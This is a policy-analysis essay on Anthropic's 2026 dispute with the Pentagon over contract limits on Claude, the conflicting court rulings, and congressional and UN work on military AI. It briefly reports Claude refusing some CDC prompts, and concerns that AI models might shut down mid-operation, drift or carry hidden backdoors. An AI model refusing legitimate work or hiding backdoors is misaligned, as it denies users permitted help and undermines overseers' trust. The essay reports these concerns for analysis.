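American forces reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* gives two accounts of what happened next. A senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude was used, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical discussions.

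The court record does not settle who was right, but it shows that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any sanctions, that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. The Pentagon still later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic had no technical means of checking how the Pentagon used Claude, so asking a partner was one of the few ways it could learn whether the Pentagon was following the terms.

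Six days after the raid, Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy. Under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", he gave officials 180 days to put any-lawful-use language into every AI contract. This extended the demand on Anthropic to the whole industry.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts and arguments by email from December to March. The tone was polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if they could not agree.

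Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's worries understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not agree. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

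At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The next day the United States began striking Iran, with Claude in use inside the Maven targeting system.

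On 2 March, three days after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum giving the government's reasons. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What the other suppliers accepted

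Axios reported that by February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the safeguards they apply to ordinary users when the Pentagon used their models on unclassified systems. The Pentagon was pressing all three to accept an "all lawful purposes" standard on classified systems too. An official said one had already agreed and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. He also admitted that Claude would be hard for the military to replace quickly, because the other companies were behind on specialised government work.

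OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the any-lawful-use clause and, according to Rosen, reportedly also obtained safeguards: limits on mass domestic surveillance, a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, deployment only through the cloud, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers inside the Pentagon. Nobody has published the contract. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Within days OpenAI was publicly explaining what the contract would prevent, especially in surveillance of Americans.

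If the reports are right, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to the two limits it had refused to leave in Anthropic's contract. The wording may explain this, because the Pentagon can change its own policy, so a promise to follow current law and policy on autonomous weapons leaves it in control in a way that a flat ban does not. Or the Pentagon may have objected to Anthropic more than to the limits, which is close to what one of the courts concluded. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations without the contract text.

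### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's position is stronger than Hegseth's posts make it sound. Its main argument is that the elected president and Congress, with the courts, should set the limits on what soldiers may do. On this view, a company that writes its own limits into a contract is governing without having been elected, and the next company may have worse judgment. The Pentagon also said it wanted neither of the banned uses. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who denied wanting weapons that operate without human involvement and promised not to let any company "dictate the terms" of operational decisions.

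The limits were also vague. The administration official told Axios that both categories had considerable grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each case. This complaint is fair, because even the Pentagon's own lawyers would struggle to say whether a drone swarm that hunts down a scattered tank formation is autonomous, and a commander would have less time to decide.

The most practical worry is that a restriction might take effect in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a general would probably not want to call a supplier during an attack. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, had also found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using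 the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic fixed the problem with its partners, but an official could reasonably wonder whether military users might run into similar refusals.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the same case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a vendor staying inside critical systems while reserving control over lawful uses.

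The argument about democratic control has a gap, though, because Congress has passed no general law on either banned use. "Lawful" therefore mostly means whatever older statutes and the Pentagon's own policies allow. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on both subjects. Checks inside the Pentagon were also weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had filled only three of its ten responsible AI posts as of February 2026, the month of the ultimatum. The department's responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

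A supplier's private limits are a poor substitute for law, and Rosen, who does not defend the designation, agrees. But when the Pentagon demanded terms allowing any lawful use, there was little law to limit that use.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to his action under a 2010 provision on sensitive defence systems. The other suit went straight to the appeals court in Washington, as the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires.

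Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, for the next few months, Anthropic could work for civilian agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

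On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, and it argued that a silent refusal would have worried it just as much.

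Lin did not accept that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and raised Anthropic's clearances. The record does not mention a supply-chain risk until after the press had reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic or gone on to discuss its new Mythos model with the company.

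She found other faults with the designation:

- The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- The secretary had to consider milder measures, such as simply buying from someone else. The record contained only a bare statement that none was available.
- The government had to give an American company notice and a chance to reply first, unless it could show real urgency.
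- Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had no legal basis at all, as the government's lawyers conceded.

Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. As Popular AI (2026) argues in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer may reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the vendor for those terms.

The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on what the company did, not on its motive.

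Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model once it was installed. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained" models that shut down without notice and cause military operations to fail.

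Katsas accepted that the Pentagon might have given notice too late, but thought the error was harmless because Anthropic had later put its arguments to Hegseth and lost. He agreed that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for wanting AI regulation.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
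|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2010 provision on defence systems | 2018 supply-chain act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the risk is of sabotage or subversion | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Had to come first | Could come afterwards |
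| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The two courts disagree less than the outcomes suggest. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. They do disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and Lin had more evidence, including the continuing negotiations and Michael's references to the press.

The appeals ruling is also very broad, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. Lin recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Katsas, Anthropic differed from other developers in its refusal. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this ground. She thought "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant deliberate and deceptive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree or be designated.

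If both rulings stand, the Pentagon cannot punish a supplier for arguing publicly about military AI, but it can exclude one for limiting how its AI is used. The appeals ruling matters more to anyone who hopes companies will restrain armies.

### Since the rulings

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the defense secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors, and that an American company now gets less protection than an alleged foreign terrorist group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because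 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. In early September, between Lin's ruling and the appeals court's, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

Other parts of the government have been more practical. In April, Anthropic gave some agencies access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy it.

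### Three kinds of reason

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits, and neither was mainly about future catastrophe. It limited autonomous weapons because present models were unreliable. Amodei told Michael in January that the limits came from how "these particular models behave", including their failure modes. In his February statement he said that today's frontier systems were not reliable enough. He also supported the partly autonomous weapons Ukraine uses and said that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to American defence. The objection was technical, so a better model would remove it.

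Anthropic's reason for restricting surveillance was to protect people's rights. It argued that AI lets a government learn things about Americans that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. Amodei added that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with "rapidly growing capabilities". His claim concerns where AI is heading, but the danger was already present because agencies can buy the data now.

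Fear of future AI probably helps explain why people at Anthropic were willing to lose a large customer over the limits, though the arguments for the limits were not based on it. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 on the premise that AI development should put safety first. In a long essay in January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

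Officials also linked worry about future AI to limits on present weapons, and they saw both as obstacles. AFP's *Anthropic at loggerheads with US military over AI use* (2026) reports that the administration had accused Anthropic of a "doomer" attitude. Hegseth mocked the company's "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on extinction risk.

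Michael's memorandum also borrowed concerns from AI safety researchers who fear losing control of AI, warning that a model might drift, hide biases or contain backdoors. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument for caution about AI models helped to remove a supplier that was being cautious about weapons. The Pentagon did not apply it to Anthropic's competitors, so it is hard to believe that the argument drove the decision.

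### The cover claim after the dispute

If work on future risk gives companies cover for military business, Anthropic should have had more cover than any other company. Until late 2025, the claim fit Anthropic fairly well, since it built a large classified business while its public reputation rested on safety.

Anthropic then had to choose whether to accept the clause, and refusing it was expensive. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company in alarm. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic estimated that, if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue. Anthropic made these forecasts as a plaintiff, and Lin's injunction prevented part of the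 loss. But a company that wanted only to look responsible could have accepted the clause and announced safeguards that outsiders could not read.

Anthropic may not have refused on principle alone. Axios reported unease among its engineers about working with the Pentagon, so the company could have lost staff by giving way. Amodei also knew that Claude was hard to replace and may have expected Hegseth to back down. If so, the refusal was partly a bargaining tactic, but Anthropic kept to it after the designation, when the tactic had plainly failed.

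Khlaaf accused Anthropic of "safety theater," a phrase Amodei had used about OpenAI. She thinks debate about the company's red lines distracted people from the unreliability of generative AI in every kind of targeting, and she notes that Anthropic had made proposals for autonomous drone swarms. The red lines did not rule out targeting support. Claude could propose and rank hundreds of targets in Iran without crossing either one, because officers approved the strikes. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

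The surveillance limit protected only Americans. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (Irion, 2026) traces the distinction to American constitutional law, which protects domestic communications and leaves foreigners abroad open to interception. A ban on surveillance of Americans does nothing for a Palestinian whose calls an army records or a European whose messages the National Security Agency collects. Anthropic defended the limit by arguing that mass *domestic* surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and it supports lawful foreign intelligence work. That position is coherent for an American defence supplier but weak on human rights.

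Irion also doubts that contract terms can stop a military from using a model for mass surveillance, and thinks only limits built into the model would work. Lin's findings support this doubt, since Anthropic could neither monitor the military's use of its model nor enforce its terms. But Katsas feared that built-in limits would fail soldiers in the field, and under the appeals ruling they look even more like a supply-chain risk than contract terms do.

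The critics are right that the limits were narrow, and probably right that they drew attention away from targeting. But this doesn't show that a focus on future capabilities weakened restrictions on present military uses. If anything shielded Anthropic from criticism of its targeting work, it was two limits on near-term uses, which it defended on grounds of reliability and rights. Its work on the risks of biological weapons and runaway AI had little to do with it. Critics also kept raising targeting. Reporters described Claude's part in the Iran strikes within days, and witnesses raised human control of AI targeting in Congress in September.

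### Attention, scope and a sample of four

The dispute also counts against at least the simple form of the claim that warnings about future AI draw attention away from present harms. Pollsters who had seldom asked Americans about military AI asked several times within a month, and members of Congress soon proposed bills on both limits. The company most associated with distant dangers had made two present ones front-page news. Khlaaf's objection survives in a narrower form, because one military question drew attention away from another. The news was more about fully autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon said it did not want, than about decision-support systems, which it was already using.

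The scope claim has more support. No frontier AI law played a part in the dispute, and Anthropic's safety framework did not apply because nobody alleged that Claude had crossed a dangerous threshold. The lawyers argued over procurement laws from 2010 and 2018 that Congress wrote to address infiltrated supply chains. The case cannot show that concern about frontier risk displaced restrictions on present uses, because Congress might have left the same gap without that concern, and the gaps in surveillance law certainly predate it.

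All four suppliers had published frontier safety frameworks, so having one did not predict whether a company would hold out. Anthropic, which did hold out, had gone furthest in making safety its reason for existing. That fits the view that concern about future AI can strengthen limits on present use. But four companies are a very small sample, and Anthropic differed from the rest in other ways, including its head start on classified networks. The case can refute the idea that concern for future risk always weakens a company's military limits, but it can't show how often such concern strengthens them, especially since people study Anthropic because it refused.

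It is also unclear whether Anthropic's refusal restrained the armed forces. The Pentagon found another supplier, OpenAI, as it did when Google left Project Maven. If OpenAI's safeguards are real, and OpenAI sought them because of the dispute, the refusal may have improved OpenAI's contract. If the safeguards only restate current policy, the Pentagon ended up with fewer limits than it had accepted in July 2025.

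### Who took Anthropic's side

The dispute was in principle a chance for people who fear future AI and people who oppose present uses to act together, as Stix and Maas had hoped. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in Lin's court, warning that the sanctions would silence the experts best placed to discuss "catastrophic misuse". In the appeals court, employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in a personal capacity, even though OpenAI had taken the contract. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which are concerned about present surveillance, filed a joint brief. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation did the same with others. Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, retired officers and the technology industry's trade associations also supported Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief on the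 appeals docket supporting the Pentagon.

These groups mainly shared an objection to the punishment. A trade association worried about its members' contracts may not want any limit on targeting software, and a former judge may care only about due process. Stix and Maas describe a similar kind of agreement, in which people back the same rule for different reasons, but the rule here concerned the government's power over its suppliers. The docket lists no brief from AI Now, where Khlaaf works, or from any group that campaigns mainly on extinction risk. The sharpest critics of military AI had little reason to join, since they thought the company's limits were part of the problem.

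## Law-making on military AI in Congress and in international talks

During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide what armies may do with AI. A Senate committee drafted such rules in June 2026, while governments in Geneva were still arguing about a treaty on autonomous weapons. Neither had produced binding rules by that autumn. If concern about future AI crowds out work on present military uses, law-making on those uses should have slowed after 2023, as the concern grew. Instead, it sped up in Congress and remained about as slow in Geneva as it had been before ChatGPT.

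### The Senate committee's rules

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. As Arms Control Today reported, its AI rules largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted that language into the draft. The committee would:

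- require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in Directive 3000.09, and systems that let commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force
- make sure that operators can supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control
- make the military keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- write the directive's review of autonomous weapons into law, with criteria for testing them in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt
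- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the rules on supervision and shutdown are the committee's attempt to define the phrase. They still allow a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as a person can monitor and stop it.

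The record-keeping rule may matter more than the rules on shutdown. Outsiders cannot tell how carefully Israeli analysts checked the people Lavender marked, because only the army has the records. A law requiring an army to keep the data and reasoning behind each target would give investigators records to check. The committee wrote rules for military AI as well as for autonomous weapons, so the record-keeping rule could cover software like Maven, which the directive leaves out. Whether it does will depend on how the final act defines the systems it covers, and the Pentagon would have reason to argue for a narrow definition.

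The repository might miss some of the worst errors. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) cites the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argues that outdated information led Maven to target the school in Minab. He blames the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make the mistake deadly. If he is right, the software did what its designers intended with the data it had, so an officer filling in a form could decide that nothing had failed.

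The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its rules set conditions on a rapid expansion, much like the Biden administration's 2024 framework.

Even so, they would constrain the Pentagon in one important way, because a defense secretary can change a directive without Congress but cannot change a statute. Five days before the committee finished, President Trump had told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to rewrite Directive 3000.09. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore describe a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as effectively overriding the president's order on human involvement in lethal force. That slightly overstates its effect, because requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean a person must approve every strike.

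### Did the least catastrophic uses get the weakest rules?

Several Democrats had proposed stricter rules. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons as well as to launch them. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill, and Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee took substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill but left out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

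| Use of AI | Committee's rule | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch a nuclear weapon | Banned | None needed |
| Targeting nuclear weapons | Not banned | Ban in Gillibrand's bill |
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed after review and testing, with means to intervene | Few details differ from present policy |
| Software that recommends targets | Records and human responsibility, if the definition covers it | Depends on the final definition |
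| Surveillance of Americans | General protections | More specific protections in rival Democratic bills |

The strictest rule covers the most catastrophic use and one of the loosest covers surveillance, as critics of the catastrophic-risk framing would predict. Nuclear targeting does not fit this pattern, because the committee did not prohibit that use even though a flawed list of nuclear targets could help cause a disaster as large as a mistaken launch.

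Military usefulness explains the pattern better. Hardly any officer wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, so the Pentagon loses almost nothing from a ban on that. AI that sorts satellite images for nuclear planners or searches intercepted messages is useful to the military, and the Armed Services Committee restricted both uses lightly. The committee also had an ordinary reason to say less about surveillance, which falls partly under the intelligence and judiciary committees.

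The records of these bills' sponsors are some evidence that concern about future AI and concern about military AI go together. Schiff, who introduced one of the military bills, later wrote the MONITOR Act on frontier models. His record alone shows only that a legislator can work on both. But according to the attention claim, politicians who take up frontier AI will drop military AI, and Schiff did not.

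### A bill held up by the Iran war

The committee sent the defence bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, even though it contained his provision, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress.

The same war has dominated the bill's progress ever since. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 4 June after heated debates about Iran and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war. The House passed its bill a week later, by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats against. According to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), House leaders also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification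 rules, before sending the package to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes for that act.

The full Senate had still not passed a version by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a House-passed bill with a Senate committee draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to put limits on military AI in the final act. Congress can also restrict the Pentagon by withholding money, but the spending bill was unfinished too. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was a draft for committee use on 15 November.

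Congress usually finishes the authorization act in December, after negotiators from both chambers merge their versions. Those negotiations could weaken the AI rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the House is generally friendlier to industry and the Senate is sometimes more rigid. Subramanyam has sponsored similar rules in the House, but he belongs to the minority party.

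If anything distracted Congress from military AI in 2026, it was a war and a fight over voting rules. The Democrats who wrote the AI rules also helped delay the bill that contained them, and none of the explanations for the delay involves extinction or frontier models. But the war also made the dangers of fast targeting much harder for legislators to ignore.

### From a 2023 bill to a nuclear ban

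The proposed ban on autonomous nuclear launches has the clearest connection to fear of catastrophe. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, introduced it in April 2023 as the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

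At least two of the bill's sponsors supported a limit on military AI while also worrying about a future AI catastrophe. Lieu signed the statement on extinction risk a month after introducing the bill, and Beyer later co-wrote the SAFE AI Act.

The bill's sponsors were trying to turn an existing promise into law. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. People had worried about computers starting a nuclear war since the Cold War, so fear of frontier models can explain the bill's timing better than its content.

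Congress then adopted a weaker version in the authorization act for 2025, which declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China also agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The stricter rule in the 2024 framework can no longer be relied on, because President Trump has ordered a replacement. The current limit is therefore mostly a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and the outright ban depends on the 2027 bill.

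Nuclear powers are less willing to accept such limits from others. In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* recorded 115 votes for it, 8 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. At the same session, a broader resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, won 163 votes to 5. The subject more closely tied to catastrophe was harder to agree on because it involved weapons that a few powerful states regard as essential.

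### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through added protocols, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. The convention has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal. They have been talking about autonomous weapons since 2014.

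In 2023 the CCW's members told a Group of Governmental Experts to "consider and formulate" parts of an agreement by consensus (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The experts could do this while governments still disagreed about whether the agreement would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it after each session.

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

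The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Even a strong treaty using this definition would leave out much of the software this debate is about, including Lavender, which only recommended targets. The experts' mandate concerned lethal autonomous weapons, a subject they had chosen years before anyone proposed a compute threshold.

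The members' review conference, held about every five years, met in Geneva in November 2026. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028.

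Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations for the rest of the week, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the wording. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence is detailed enough to be useful:

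1. By Thursday evening, some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
2. On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain.
3. At about two on Saturday morning it proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
4. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

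The members agreed that experts would report back in 2028, but whether the result will be binding is undecided. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since the experts must now work on an instrument instead of parts of one, but this is very little progress after twelve years of talks.

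Russia was the most obstructive member, but *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Israel and the United States also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document that mixed binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

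### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show what positions governments take when none has a veto, though its resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023. The UN recorded Russia and India among the five votes against, and China among the abstentions.

The committee has adopted another resolution every year since. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). The next one called on the Geneva group to finish its draft with a view to negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The campaign reported the latest vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. After each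 committee vote, the full Assembly votes again, and more or fewer delegations may take part. The totals for the full Assembly come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
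| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026 | 163 for | |

Support for the resolutions was already very high in the first year and has hardly changed since, even though public alarm about future AI rose sharply over the same period. The first resolution also came in the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. That timing fits poorly with the claim that concern about future AI draws attention away from present military uses, though ChatGPT and the drone war in Ukraine could have increased interest in both subjects.

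The United States backed a resolution on military AI in 2024 and voted against a similar one in 2025, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected that the text risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful" step towards global governance. The Trump administration objects to international rules on civilian AI for similar reasons, so its vote appears to reflect a general dislike of such rules.

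### Two series of summits

Governments also hold the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. All of these summits have produced voluntary statements, so the two series are easy to compare.

| | Military AI summits | AI safety summits |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Hague, February 2023. About 60 countries backed a call to action, including the US and China. Israel attended but did not sign | Bletchley Park, November 2023. The US and China were among 28 countries that signed, with the EU |
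| Second | Seoul, September 2024. About 60 countries backed a "blueprint for action". The US signed and China did not | Seoul, May 2024. Sixteen companies promised frontier safety frameworks |
| Third | A Coruña, February 2026. Only 35 of 85 countries signed. The US and China did not | Paris, February 2025. About 60 countries signed, including China. The US and Britain did not |
| Fourth | None yet | New Delhi, February 2026. More than 80 countries signed, including the US and China |

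Russia took no part in the military summits, and the organisers of the first did not invite it. The United States also sponsored a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states endorsed. It asks them to make sure their use of AI complies with the law of war, but prohibits no particular weapon.

The military and safety summits ran at about the same pace for two years. Then the military summits lost American support and many other signatures. The safety summits lost American support in Paris and regained it in New Delhi, after the organisers had shifted the emphasis from catastrophic risk to spreading AI's benefits. The American refusals in Paris and A Coruña both followed the change of government in Washington, which explains them better than competition between the two series does.

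The safety summits led several governments to set up institutes that test advanced models, and the frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became legal duties in California and the EU. The military summits have produced no equivalent. One reason is that AI companies were willing to publish plans for limiting biological weapons risks, whereas an army that opened its targeting system to outside testers would reveal secrets to its enemies.

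### A campaign by people who fear extinction

The Future of Life Institute's long campaign is the strongest evidence that concern about future AI can support limits on present weapons. The institute was founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. In July 2015 it published an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and warned that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Thousands of AI researchers signed the letter, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Campaigners showed the institute's film *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva in 2017.

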